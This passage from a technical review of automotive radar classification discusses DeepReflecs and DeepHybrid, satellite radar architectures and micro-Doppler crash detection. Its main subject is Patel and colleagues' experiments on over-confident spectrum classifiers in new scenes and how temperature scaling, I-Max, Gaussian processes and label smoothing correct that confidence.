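| | DeepReflecs | DeepHybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Input | List of reflections, five numbers each | 32-by-32 spectrum patch and up to 30 cross sections |
| Samples | 214,145 | About 65,000 |
| Class-averaged accuracy | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| Parameters | 1,284 | About 25,600 |

The 87.2% is the unweighted average of DeepReflecs' four class scores. It is a fairer match for DeepHybrid's figure than the better-known 93.4%, which gives more weight to the many easy car samples. The 2.7-point gap can't settle the dispute because the two results come from different datasets. Settling it would require training both networks on the same recordings with the same split, which neither team did.

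The 2019 experiment gives some support to the argument about training data. Fading the surroundings by formula worked better than giving the network a distance map and leaving it to learn the same thing. The benefit of cross sections in DeepHybrid looks like a second example, but it is weaker evidence because the patch did not include the distance. DeepHybrid is evidence against Ulrich and colleagues' argument about network size. Its 25,600 parameters are twenty times as many as DeepReflecs has, but still few enough for small embedded processors.

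### Cheaper links and faster chips

The cost argument has changed most since 2020. In the Texas Instruments article *是否准备好迎接新兴汽车雷达卫星架构？*, Arora (2024) describes the typical radar as doing all its own processing and sending the results over a slow vehicle network or 100-megabit Ethernet. Carmakers were starting to replace it with "satellite" radars, which perform only the range transform and stream the result to a central computer over gigabit Ethernet.

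In March 2026, NVIDIA presented a system in which the radars send raw samples to the car's central computer. A dedicated processor there computes the Fourier transforms for five radars 30 times a second, and the intermediate spectra stay in memory, where a neural network can use them. NVIDIA ran the system in real time with production radars made by ChengTech.

The five radars produce about 540 megabytes of raw data per second, compared with 4.8 for point clouds, which would fit on a single 100-megabit line. The front radar generates 6 megabytes of raw data per frame, or 1.44 gigabits per second at 30 frames a second, which is too much for one of the gigabit links that Arora describes. Moving raw data therefore still takes a lot of bandwidth, and NVIDIA justifies it by savings elsewhere. It claims that a radar without its own processor costs over 30% less and takes up about 20% less space,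 and that the whole system uses about 20% less power.

These claims come from NVIDIA, which sells the central computer, and they include no classification results. The company also claims a hundredfold increase in available information, but that figure is a count of bits, and most cells of a spectrum hold noise.

Other suppliers are also moving toward streaming raw radar data to a central processor. *使用单芯片 8 x 8 级联收发器实现 4D 雷达成像* (Almeida and Dhanabalan, 2025) describes a Texas Instruments radar chip that supports this. Internet Info Agency reported in February 2026 that the Chinese supplier Desay SV had launched a radar of this kind and that carmakers had already selected it.

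The alternative is to put more computing power into the radar. According to 凤凰网's *千里科技扔下关键一子，让AI长进雷达里* (2026), a Chinese press report from October, Qianli Technology has released a radar with a built-in neural processor rated at 10 trillion operations a second. The radar can classify objects on board, send pre-detection data to the central computer, or combine the two. The article gives no accuracy figures and lists reliability on real roads among the things Qianli still has to prove.

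By a rough estimate, a classifier would need little of that capacity. The 2019 network performs about 44 million multiplications per patch and nearly as many additions, so classifying a hundred objects 17 times a second would take about 0.15 trillion operations a second, or 1.5% of the processor's rated speed. The Fourier transforms and the tracking also use the processor, and chips rarely reach their rated speed, but the amount of computation is no longer a strong reason to avoid spectra on such hardware. However, labelled recordings are still scarce, and a spectrum still depends on the radar that measured it.

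### Wheels in the last five metres

Better radars also produce richer reflections, so a point cloud can carry some of the detail once found only in spectra. In *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (August 2026), Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues used such dense reflections to detect a car just before a collision, early enough to prepare airbags and seat belts. Their network finds one car and estimates its position, heading and speed, but does not distinguish between types of object.

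It relies on the micro-Doppler signature of the wheels. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the car's speed, while the point touching the road is stationary. The radar return from a car approaching at 20 km/h therefore contains a range of speeds around that of its body. The research radar detected this spread up to about 14 m away.

Zaumseil and colleagues draw the reflections onto a bird's-eye image of 416 by 416 pixels, with each pixel about 10 cm wide. The three colour channels hold distance, radial speed and radar cross section. A detector from the YOLO family then detects objects in this image. It is "anchor-based", meaning that it learns to correct boxes of preset shapes. A small additional network estimates the car's speed.

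The radar stood still while one car drove past it or towards it at 20 km/h. This produced 8,062 training frames and 3,242 test frames. The test frames came from complete runs that were kept out of training. The point clouds were extremely dense, averaging about 711 reflections per frame, and two-thirds of these came from the wheels.

To measure what the wheels contribute, Zaumseil and colleagues made two altered versions of the recordings. In one they gave the wheel reflections the speed of the car's body, and in the other they deleted the wheel reflections. The table shows how often the network missed the car, both overall and in the hardest frames, in which the car was less than 5 m away and on course to hit the front of the radar vehicle.

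| Test data | Missed, of all 3,242 frames | Missed, of the 208 hardest frames |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34 | 29 (13.9%) |
| Wheel speeds replaced | 50 | 36 (17.3%) |
| Wheel reflections deleted | 126 | 72 (34.6%) |

The large jump in the last row comes from deleting reflections, which removes the wheels' positions along with their speeds. The speeds alone account for seven of the 208 frames, but they matter more for locating the car. Replacing them increased the position error along one axis from 0.20 m to 0.49 m in the hardest frames.

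Even these differences may overstate the value of micro-Doppler. Zaumseil and colleagues trained the network only on unaltered recordings, so testing it on altered ones also introduced a domain shift. A network trained without wheel data might have learned to use other features.

Thickening the dots in the image helped much more. Zaumseil and colleagues replaced each pixel with the largest absolute value among itself and its eight neighbours, which turns the scattered dots into a more continuous outline. With this step in training, the network missed four of the 208 hardest frames instead of 29. The wheel tests used the version without thickening, so they don't show how much micro-Doppler would add to the better detector.

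The team also tried the method on a production radar from the supplier Continental, combining four corner sensors on a parked vehicle. The sensors gave only about nine reflections per frame. In five of six sample runs, the network located the car more accurately along one axis than an advanced tracker did, but its heading and speed estimates were worse in all six. The network's advantage is that it needs only one frame, whereas a tracker needs several measurements to settle and may not have time to collect them when a car emerges from behind an obstacle.

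Zaumseil and colleagues trained a separate network for each radar, so their results don't show whether a network trained on the research radar would work on Continental's. Ulrich and colleagues never tested their claim that reflections carry over between radar versions, and Cozma and colleagues used only one prototype. None of the three teams reserved a separate location for testing.

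## The same network in a second scene

In their 2021 study of uncertainty, Patel and colleagues set up a second scene to test how accurate a spectrum classifier would be there, and whether its confidence would fall if its accuracy did. Accuracy fell from 81.67% to 59.40%, but confidence barely changed, even for wrong answers.

### Seven objects, rearranged

The radar, the automatic labelling and the method of cutting out patches were the same as in the 2019 experiment. Six of the seven classes were also the same, but a pedestrian replaced the garbage container. Only the vehicle carrying the radar moved, so the pedestrian had no micro-Doppler signature from walking.

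For the second scene, the researchers rearranged the objects and drove between them in different patterns. They also used different models of car, bicycle and motorbike, and different pedestrians. They don't mention new examples of the construction barrier, the baby carriage or the stop sign.

In the first scene, the driving patterns were repeated several times. One repetition was kept for validation and one for testing, and the rest were used for training. All the objects were within 30 m.

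| Set | Recorded in | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | First scene | 192,186 |
| Validation | First scene, separate repetition | 2,446 |
| Same-scene test | First scene, separate repetition | 22,954 |
| New-scene test | Second scene | 33,895 |

It is unclear why one repetition gave 2,446 patches and another 22,954.

The same-scene test is easier than the 2019 test, in which the vehicle followed curves that it had not driven in training. In the same-scene test, the vehicle repeated the driving patterns from training, so the radar recorded each object from similar angles and beside the same neighbouring objects. The test frames come from separate drives, but many probably closely match a training frame. This may explain much of the difference between 82% in 2021 and 65% in 2019. The 2021 networks also had about five times as many training patches, and they no longer had to distinguish baby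 carriages from garbage containers, which the earlier network had confused.

The network's three convolutional layers had 16, 32 and 64 filters, half as many as before, followed by the same two ordinary layers of 512 and 32 units. If the patches kept their old size, the first ordinary layer had about 2.1 million weights, or 11 for every training patch, compared with more than 100 in 2019. Patel and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights, using only the first scene. They also tested three ways of correcting the networks' confidence after training (temperature scaling, I-Max and Gaussian processes), but the results below are for the uncorrected networks.

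### Two measures of confidence

If a network is well calibrated, its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from this. Patel and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into groups of equal size, and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (N_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

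N is the number of answers and N_b is the number in group b. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detection, still describes ECE as the usual measure for classifiers. Detectors need a variant that replaces accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are correct.

The second measure, mean maximal confidence (MMC), is the average confidence over a chosen set S of answers:

MMC = (1/|S|) · Σ max p(k)

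Here max p(k) is the largest class probability for each patch. The MMC is most useful when calculated separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because a good classifier should have a high MMC when it is correct and a low one when it is not.

Here is an invented example with 400 answers in four groups of 100.

| Group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
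| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 4 |

The ECE is 0.12, the average of the four gaps. If every answer has its group's average confidence, the MMC is 0.87 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones.

Confidence exceeds accuracy in all four groups, so the ECE equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, or 0.835 − 0.715 = 0.12. If the network were under-confident in some groups, those gaps would still add to the ECE but would partly cancel the others in the overall difference. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore an upper limit on a network's average confidence, and equals it if the network is over-confident in every group.

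### Less accuracy, the same confidence

| | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.67% (± 0.22) | 59.40% (± 1.03) |
| ECE | 0.117 (± 0.04) | 0.307 (± 0.04) |
| MMC, wrong answers | 0.82 (± 0.08) | 0.85 (± 0.07) |

The figures are averages over the ten networks, with standard deviations in brackets. The share of wrong answers more than doubled in the second scene, from 18% to 41%. The accuracy of 59.40% is still four times what guessing would achieve, and Patel and colleagues call the networks' ability to recognise most of the second scene impressive. Patel likewise concluded in his 2022 thesis that radar classifiers can generalise to new surroundings, driving patterns and examples of a class.

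Patel and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence and found severe over-confidence in both scenes. If the network was over-confident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE, which gives 0.817 + 0.117 = 0.93 in the first scene and 0.594 + 0.307 = 0.90 in the second. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and average confidence by about three. The three-point fall is uncertain because the ECE varied by 0.04 from one network to another.

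The average confidence of the right answers can be calculated from the same figures, because the overall average is a weighted mix of right and wrong answers. It is about 0.96 in the first scene and 0.94 in the second. Confidence was therefore about 14 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the first scene, but only about nine points higher in the second. That change is within the variation among networks, but a nine-point gap is little help in deciding which answers to trust.

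If a car ignored every answer with less than 70% confidence, at least half of the wrong answers in the second scene would still pass. Their average confidence was 0.85, which would be impossible if more than half had fallen below 70%, even if all the others had a confidence of 100%. The errors that passed would make up at least about 20% of all answers in the second scene, compared with a minimum of about 7% in the first. A threshold that seemed tolerable in the first scene could therefore let through far more errors in the second, and the average confidence would give almost no warning.

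Accuracy also varied more between networks in the second scene, with a standard deviation of 1.03 points compared with 0.22 in the first. Validation accuracy in the first scene is therefore a poor guide to which network will do best elsewhere.

### Farther objects and a third scene

In a second paper from 2021, *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra using Label Smoothing*, Patel and colleagues extended the range from 30 m to 43 m and added a third scene, in which the vehicle only drove straight towards the objects. They used part of the first scene, which now contained 414,281 patches, to train and validate ten new networks of the same design. The paper is mainly about label smoothing, a way of training with less absolute labels, but it also reports results for networks trained without it.

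| Test | Accuracy | ECE | MMC, wrong answers | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second scene, up to 30 m (first paper) | 59.40% | 0.307 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Second scene, up to 43 m | 52.50% | 0.227 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Third scene, up to 43 m | 57.05% | 0.191 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Distant objects probably caused the lower accuracy in the second scene. The extended range added 15,831 patches there. If the new networks still classified 59.4% of the nearer patches correctly, they must have classified only about 38% of the added ones correctly. At 35 m, a stop sign appears as a single small peak barely above the noise, and Patel and colleagues note that a pedestrian, or a car at 80 m, can produce a similar peak.

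Confidence was much lower than in the first paper, which doesn't support the idea that radar networks always give wrong answers with 85% confidence. The paper doesn't explain the change, but one plausible reason is that the training data now included distant objects too ambiguous for the network to fit perfectly. The larger amount of data may also have helped. Average confidence was still 19 to 23 points higher than accuracy, and the calibration error grew considerably with distance. Accuracy was worst for distant objects, but the wrong answers there still had an average confidence of more than 50%.

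### Spoiling the signal on purpose

A new scene changes many things at once and by an unknown amount, so Patel and colleagues also corrupted the existing test patches in seven ways and at three strengths. One type of corruption was speckle noise, which increases with signal strength. The objects, viewing angles and surroundings stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy was due to the corruption.

| Strength of corruption | Accuracy, first paper (up to 30 m) | Accuracy, second paper (second scene, up to 43 m) |
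|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 52.50% |
| Weak | 75.85% | 50.1% |
| Medium | 51.31% | 33.2% |
| Strong | 37.33% | 23.8% |

The results under corruption are averages over all seven corruption types. Those in the first column must come from the first scene, because accuracy under weak corruption is well above the 59.40% that the networks reached in the second scene.

Accuracy fell steeply between weak and medium corruption, by about 25 percentage points in the first column. Average confidence stayed high and, according to the second paper, was roughly the same at all three strengths, so a car could not have used it to detect that its radar was working badly. If confidence had remained at 0.93 in the first scene, it would have exceeded accuracy by 56 percentage points under strong corruption.

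Patel and colleagues chose corruptions that a real radar could plausibly encounter, but they acknowledge that these don't accurately simulate real disturbances. A "medium" corruption can't be translated into a particular rate of rainfall or level of interference from another car's radar. The experiment shows how the networks respond as the signal gets worse, but not how often a car would encounter signals that bad.

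### Objects outside the list

The last test used patches of five objects outside the seven classes, including metal objects, sand bags and concrete blocks. Since no class was correct, the best output was an equal probability for each class, or about 14%. Instead, the networks assigned very high confidence to their predicted classes. Patel and colleagues show this in a chart but don't state an average.

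A softmax classifier can't be perfectly calibrated on objects outside its seven classes, however it is trained. Its accuracy on them is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The seven probabilities add up to one, so the largest is always at least 14% and the ECE can't fall below 0.14. To reject unknown objects, the car needs an extra rule, such as ignoring answers below a certain confidence. That rule helps little if unknown objects receive confidence as high as known ones.

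The test also covers only part of the problem, because the researchers had already located the objects and cut out the patches. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on 3D detection in autonomous vehicles generally, notes that a detector may miss an unknown object altogether or mistake it for a known one with too much confidence. The 2021 experiment measured only the second kind of error.

A network may confuse objects that look alike to the radar even when they belong to separate classes. In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, a network trained to label whole scenes using a low-resolution radar could not distinguish metal dumpsters from vehicles, although the dumpsters belonged to a separate class.

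Much of the newer radar research on unknown inputs concerns people at short range. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (2023) gives the example of a system that monitors a toilet cabin for falls. If a robot vacuum cleaner drove in, the system would report normal or abnormal human activity because those are its only categories. *FOOD* (2024) detects unknown inputs in face recognition with a 60 GHz radar. Its network learns to compress and then reconstruct the radar signals of known faces, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unknown one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, it wrongly accepted 6.2% of unknown ones. *FARE* (2025) also combines radar face recognition with a check for unknown inputs. These results are weak evidence of what a car radar could achieve, because a face held close to a sensor is a far more controlled target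 than a concrete block at 30 m.

*Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) addresses uncertainty in the angles of neighbouring objects, not in their class. A railway study is closer to the problem of spotting an abnormal spectrum. In *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment by Velocity-Conditioned Gaussian Spectral Modeling*, Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues (2026) measured a train's speed with a radar pointed at the track bed. One network estimates the speed from the Doppler spectrum, and a second, trained separately, predicts the spectrum expected at any given speed. If the measured spectrum doesn't match the prediction for any candidate speed, the measurement is probably faulty.

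Stelzer and colleagues tested the method on routes kept out of training. In most conditions, it detected abnormal spectra better than conventional indicators did. The two networks' speed estimates also diverged when the first network was wrong. For two of the five types of anomaly, the correlation between this disagreement and the actual error was above 0.99. All the anomalies were artificial, because the recordings contained only normal operation. The method would be harder to apply to object classes. The expected spectrum of the track bed depends largely on speed, but the spectrum of a parked car changes abruptly with the viewing angle, so a model of "normal" cars would have to allow for wide variation.

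### Why the networks are so sure

Patel and colleagues attribute much of the over-confidence to the training labels, which are usually "hard": each gives 100% to one class and nothing to the others. A stop sign 10 m away and one 35 m away get the same label, although the second may be nearly impossible to tell from a pedestrian. Training rewards the network for complete certainty in both cases.

The reward comes from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. With a hard label, the usual loss for one patch is

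L = −ln p(correct class)

The loss reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of 100%, which softmax approaches but never reaches. In the earlier example of three classes with scores of 3, 1 and 0, doubling the scores raised the first class's probability from 84% to 98%. If that class is correct, the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02. Training can therefore lower the loss by scaling up the scores, even when the network has learned nothing new about the object.

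Doubling the scores raises the loss when the network is wrong. If the second class is correct, the loss rises from 2.17 to 4.02. This increase of 1.85 is about 12 times the 0.15 by which doubling lowers the loss for a right answer. If all the patches had scores like these, doubling would lower the total loss once the network got more than about 92.5% of its training patches right. A network that has almost memorised its training set can therefore keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger, even when its accuracy on new patches is no better.

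Hard labels would do less harm if the network saw the same ambiguous patch many times. Suppose a small peak came from a stop sign in seven recordings and from a pedestrian in three. The average loss would be lowest if the network gave the stop sign a probability of 70%, which is the right confidence. But noise makes every radar patch slightly different, and a network with millions of weights can learn each patch's label separately. The cause is therefore probably hard labels combined with a network large enough to memorise them. Patel and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training patches, which would help to show how much the network memorised.

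None of this trains the network to handle patches unlike those in its training set, because the loss is calculated only on training patches. The network still gives each class a score for an unfamiliar patch, and weights that have grown large in training can turn one class's slight lead into near-certainty. Because the network's layers only multiply, add, and discard or select values, the differences between class scores eventually grow in proportion if a patch gets steadily brighter, and softmax turns them into a confidence close to 100%. An unusually strong echo from an unknown metal object may have this effect.

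### What the drop can and cannot be blamed on

The layout, the driving patterns and some of the objects all changed between the first scene and the second. The 22-point drop could be due mainly to the new car and bicycle, to unfamiliar neighbours in the patches, or to new viewing angles. If the new objects were the main cause, a manufacturer could record more models of car. If it was the unfamiliar neighbours, the manufacturer could dim the surroundings, as in 2019. Identifying the cause would require tests that change one thing at a time, such as driving the old routes through the old layout with only the car replaced.

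If the recordings from both scenes used the same barrier, baby carriage and stop sign, a large drop in accuracy for those three classes could not be due to new objects. But the paper reports only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each class.

The second scene may also have been harder for any network. The test that Zhang and colleagues later proposed for measuring domain shift would require another network, trained in the second scene and tested on separate drives there. Patel and colleagues did not train one. If such a network reached 82%, the whole drop would be due to the change of scene, but if it reached only 65%, most of the drop would reflect a harder test.

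That gap in the design matters less for the finding that the networks are over-confident, which is better supported than any particular size of domain shift. A well-calibrated network should become less confident when objects are hard to recognise, whether because of unfamiliar surroundings or the objects themselves. These networks hardly did, even when artificial corruptions were added with everything else held constant.

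The exact size would be uncertain anyway, because 59.40% comes from a single new scene. Its standard deviation of 1.03 points measures the spread among ten networks tested on the same recordings. In the second paper, the two new scenes differed by 4.6 points, although the ten networks varied by only about 0.3 points in each. A fourth scene could easily fall outside that range.

Both papers used a single radar and scenes in which nothing else moved. Moving road users might have been easier to recognise, since their micro-Doppler signature depends less on the surroundings. The single-chip network that mistook dumpsters for vehicles often recognised people walking but missed people standing or sitting still. None of these experiments shows whether confidence would be more reliable for moving objects. The sensor also stayed the same across scenes, a restriction that remains common in radar research.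 *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler HAR* (2026), a study of recognising human activities, notes that most tests in that field still use the same radar, surroundings and viewing geometry as the training data.

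## Two ways to correct the network's confidence

Part of the over-confidence is easy to remove. In their two 2021 papers, Patel and colleagues first adjusted the probabilities of trained networks, then trained new networks with labels that expressed less certainty. Both methods brought confidence much closer to accuracy but hardly increased the number of objects the networks recognised. The adjustment also worked much less well in the second scene than in the one where the researchers had fitted it.

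### Adjusting a finished network

In their study of uncertainty, Patel and colleagues tested three adjustments that convert the network's class probabilities into new ones without changing its weights. Each adjustment uses a rule fitted on the 2,446 validation patches from the first scene.

Temperature scaling is the simplest. It divides every class score z by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax:

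p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a confidence of 84% at T = 1 and 63% at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

The best T gives the lowest average loss, −ln p(correct class), on the validation patches. Training uses the same loss, but the network makes more mistakes on validation patches than on training patches, and a confident mistake increases the loss sharply. Suppose every validation patch had scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the correct class was the first for 70% of them, the second for 20% and the third for 10%. The loss would be lowest at a T of about 1.56, which gives the first class a confidence of 70%.

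I-Max uses a lookup table instead of a formula. It sorts the network's probabilities into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with one value, based on how often the class was correct for the validation patches in that bin. In the invented example used earlier to explain ECE, one group of answers had an average confidence of 95%, but only 80% of them were right. A table built from the groups in that example would replace 95% with 80%.

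The bin boundaries matter because a bin that mixes reliable and unreliable answers gives both the same value. I-Max chooses the boundaries that maximise the mutual information between bins and labels, a measure of how much the bin reveals about whether the class is correct. In the invented example, knowing which of the four groups an answer belongs to provides 0.128 bits about whether it is right. With only two bins, the best boundary is in the middle, which keeps 0.101 bits, compared with 0.091 if the boundary moves up by one group and 0.051 if it moves down by one.

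Temperature scaling multiplies every score by the same factor, 1/T, so it can't correct high scores strongly while leaving low ones almost unchanged. Gaussian-process scaling can, because it maps old scores to new ones with a curve instead of a straight line. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves, and fitting it to the validation patches gives more weight to curves that agree with the labels. For each new patch, the method samples several curves from this distribution, calculates the class probabilities with each and averages them.

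| Correction | ECE, first scene | ECE, second scene | Accuracy, second scene | MMC of wrong answers, second scene | Added time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 59.40% | 0.85 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 59.40% | 0.74 | 0.75 µs |
| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.155 | 59.15% | 0.66 | 0.76 µs |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 59.41% | 0.62 | 35.3 µs |

I-Max lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, probably because two classes that fall in the same bin get the same value, and breaking the tie can select the wrong class.

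Patel and colleagues considered the Gaussian process too slow for real-time use because of its repeated calculations, and recommended I-Max as the practical choice. The measured time alone doesn't rule out the Gaussian process, since it would add 3.5 ms per measurement for a hundred objects and the radar takes a measurement every 57 ms. But a car's processor may be much slower than the test computer, and I-Max achieves nearly the same calibration in about 2% of the time.

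### Fitted in one scene, used in another

In the first scene, I-Max nearly eliminated the calibration error. In the second, the best correction still left an ECE of 0.134, higher than that of the uncorrected networks in the first scene. The networks were still over-confident in the second scene after all three corrections.

This happens because the correction learns how often answers with a given confidence were right in the first scene. Suppose answers at 95% confidence were right 80% of the time there and 60% of the time in the second scene. The correction turns 95% into 80% in both, because it receives only the network's probabilities and no information about the scene. Fitting it on the second scene would give 60%, and the network would then be under-confident in the first. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes more generally that temperature scaling and similar methods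 offer no guarantee outside the data used for calibration.

The correction did make a drop in accuracy easier to notice. Between the first scene and the second, the uncorrected networks' accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, but their average confidence fell by only about three. With the Gaussian process, average confidence was at most 84% in the first scene (accuracy plus ECE) and, if the networks were over-confident in every group, about 73% in the second. Confidence therefore fell by up to 11 points, half the drop in accuracy.

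It is less clear whether the correction helps a car pick out the wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers in the second scene grew from about nine points to about 18. But a correction can widen this gap just by stretching the scale. If it lowers all confidences without changing their order, any threshold on the new scale lets through the same errors as some threshold on the old one. The correction then only helps an engineer choose the threshold, because answers given 70% confidence are right closer to 70% of the time. Temperature scaling can change the order a little when there are more than two classes, and the Gaussian process may change it more. Patel and colleagues don't report how many errors each method would reject for a given loss of right answers, so we can't tell whether either method makes errors easier to pick out.

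The corrections also reduced the calibration error on artificially corrupted patches at all three corruption strengths. The Gaussian process clearly lowered the networks' confidence on the five objects outside the seven classes, which is encouraging because the validation patches contained none of these objects.

### Softer labels

In the label-smoothing paper, Patel and colleagues went after what they saw as a main cause of the over-confidence, the hard labels that give 100% to one class. Label smoothing, an existing technique that they were the first to apply to radar spectra, mixes the hard label y with a distribution v over all the classes:

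ỹ = (1 − ε)·y + ε·v

ε sets the amount of smoothing. With seven equally likely classes, v is 1/7 for each class, so the label is 1 − ε + ε/7 for the true class and ε/7 for every other class. At ε = 0.1, these values are about 0.914 and 0.014.

The loss for one patch becomes

L = −Σ ỹ(k)·ln p(k)

and is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the soft label. For ε = 0.1, the true class should be 64 times as probable as any other, which requires its score to be higher by ln 64, or about 4.2. A larger lead raises the loss, whereas a hard label sets no such limit.

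A fixed ε treats a car at 10 m and a stop sign at 40 m alike, although the sign's echo contains much less information. Patel and colleagues therefore proposed two ways of setting ε for each patch. Range smoothing uses the object's distance R:

ε = 1 − exp(−α·(R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min))

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest distances in the training data. The closest object has ε = 0 and keeps its hard label. The strength α determines how soft the labels become at the other end. At the greatest distance with α = 0.5, ε is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 0.39. The true class then keeps 0.61 + 0.39/7, which is about 0.66, and each of the other six gets about 0.06. Patel and colleagues kept α below −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so that the true class always has more than half of the label.

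Power smoothing uses the average received power π of the patch:

ε = 1 − exp(−α·(1 − (π − π_min)/(π_max − π_min)))

The patch with the strongest echo keeps its hard label, and the patch with the weakest echo gets the softest label. This accounts for the object as well as its distance, because a pedestrian returns less power than a car at the same spot.

Patel and colleagues applied both rules only to the training labels. The finished network therefore takes no longer to run in the car than before, and it has to estimate its confidence from the patch itself.

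### Results in two new scenes

For each kind of label, the researchers trained ten networks on part of the first scene and tested them in the second and third scenes. Accuracy on a validation set was highest with a fixed ε of 0.1 and with α = 0.5 for the other two methods. Accuracy in the second scene starts at 52.50% here, instead of the 59.40% above, because these tests extended to 43 m instead of 30 m.

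| Labels | ECE, second scene | Accuracy, second scene | ECE, third scene | Accuracy, third scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.227 | 52.50% | 0.191 | 57.05% |
| Fixed smoothing | 0.108 | 53.05% | 0.102 | 57.35% |
| Range smoothing | 0.048 | 53.15% | 0.033 | 57.78% |
| Power smoothing | 0.036 | 53.50% | 0.033 | 57.40% |

Power smoothing removed more than four-fifths of the calibration error in both the second and third scenes. It also lowered the average confidence of wrong answers from 0.67 to 0.45 in the second scene and to 0.47 in the third. Accuracy rose by at most one point, which is more than chance differences between ten sets of starting weights would produce, but small compared with the gap of more than four points between the two scenes.

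The improvement was greatest at long range. The calibration error grew with distance under hard labels and fixed smoothing, but stayed roughly constant under range or power smoothing.

These errors are much lower than the 0.134 that remained in the second scene after the Gaussian process correction, but the two papers used different training data and distances, and their networks had different errors before correction. Patel and colleagues point out that the approaches can be combined by training with soft labels and then adjusting the finished network, but they don't report testing this.

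### How much of the gain comes from radar knowledge

Range and power smoothing vary ε from patch to patch, and they also smooth more on average than the fixed version. If the distances in the training data were spread evenly, range smoothing with α = 0.5 would have an average ε of 0.21, about twice the fixed value of 0.1.

Power smoothing softens the labels more, because its formula uses power on a linear scale and received power falls with the fourth power of distance. As an illustration, suppose an object gives the strongest echo in the dataset at 10 m and the weakest echo is close to zero. The table shows the label for the object's true class, with training distances from 10 m to 40 m.

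| Distance | Range smoothing | Power smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 m | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 30 m | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 40 m | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Nearly all of the softening by power happens in the first 10 m of the drop. A pedestrian whose echo is a tenth as strong would get a label of 0.69 even at 10 m. Under these assumptions, power smoothing softens labels strongly and almost uniformly, except for a few very bright patches.

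A fixed ε of 0.3 or 0.4 might therefore have done nearly as well. Patel and colleagues report fixed smoothing only at 0.1, the value with the best validation accuracy, so their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the distance or power from that of smoothing more. Range smoothing's calibration error is steady across distances, which suggests that the radar-specific part does help, but testing the larger fixed values would be easy and worthwhile.

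Strong smoothing could also make the networks too cautious in a familiar scene. Their average confidence can differ from their accuracy by at most the ECE, so with power smoothing it was between 50% and 57% in the second scene, where they were right 53.5% of the time. But if most training labels gave the true class a probability of about two-thirds, a network that fitted them well would also be about two-thirds confident in the first scene, where the earlier networks were right 82% of the time. The paper gives no calibration results for the first scene. Confidence and accuracy may match so closely in the new scenes partly because the labels happened to lower confidence to about the level accuracy fell to.

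### What a car gains from better confidence

Patel and colleagues present soft labels as a way to make radar perception safe. The case for soft labels is strongest when a car combines sensors. Suppose a camera gives a 70% probability that an object is a pedestrian and 30% that it is a stop sign, while the radar gives 95% for the stop sign. If the two sensors' errors are independent and both classes are equally common, multiplying the odds gives only an 11% probability of a pedestrian. If the radar's 95% is overconfident and should be 60%, using the corrected figure raises the probability of a pedestrian to 61%. The correction doesn't make the radar network more accurate, but the combined result now agrees with the camera, which is the better sensor in this example.

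A car that has to rely on radar, in fog for example, gains less from the correction. In the second scene, the network with power smoothing still misclassified 46.5% of the patches. Its confidence reflects that error rate more accurately, and the car can respond to doubtful patches by waiting for more measurements or driving more slowly. But the correction can't identify the object, and a car that slowed down for every doubtful patch would do so very often. How a braking system should use such probabilities is a separate problem.

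Distance and power may also be poor measures of how uncertain the network should be when the object is unknown. A concrete block or a piece of metal lying 5 m ahead may return a strong echo. Range smoothing leaves the labels of the closest training objects almost hard, and power smoothing does the same for those with the strongest echoes. Both therefore train the network to be nearly certain about patches like these, even though the object belongs to none of its classes. The label-smoothing paper doesn't test unknown objects, so whether this happens is an open question. The five objects from the earlier paper would have been a natural place to start.

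Pedestrians are the opposite case. If power smoothing gives them soft labels even at close range, the network may assign low confidence to a pedestrian it recognises well. Stelzer and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in their railway radar, where an unusual spectrum may still give a nearly correct speed, and a wrong speed may not show up in simple measures of the spectrum.

### Averaging several passes or networks

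Patel and colleagues excluded methods that need several network passes for each answer, which they considered too slow for a car. Later radar studies have tried some of these methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout switched on after training. Repeated passes over the same data then give slightly different results, and a wide spread suggests that the network's answer is uncertain.

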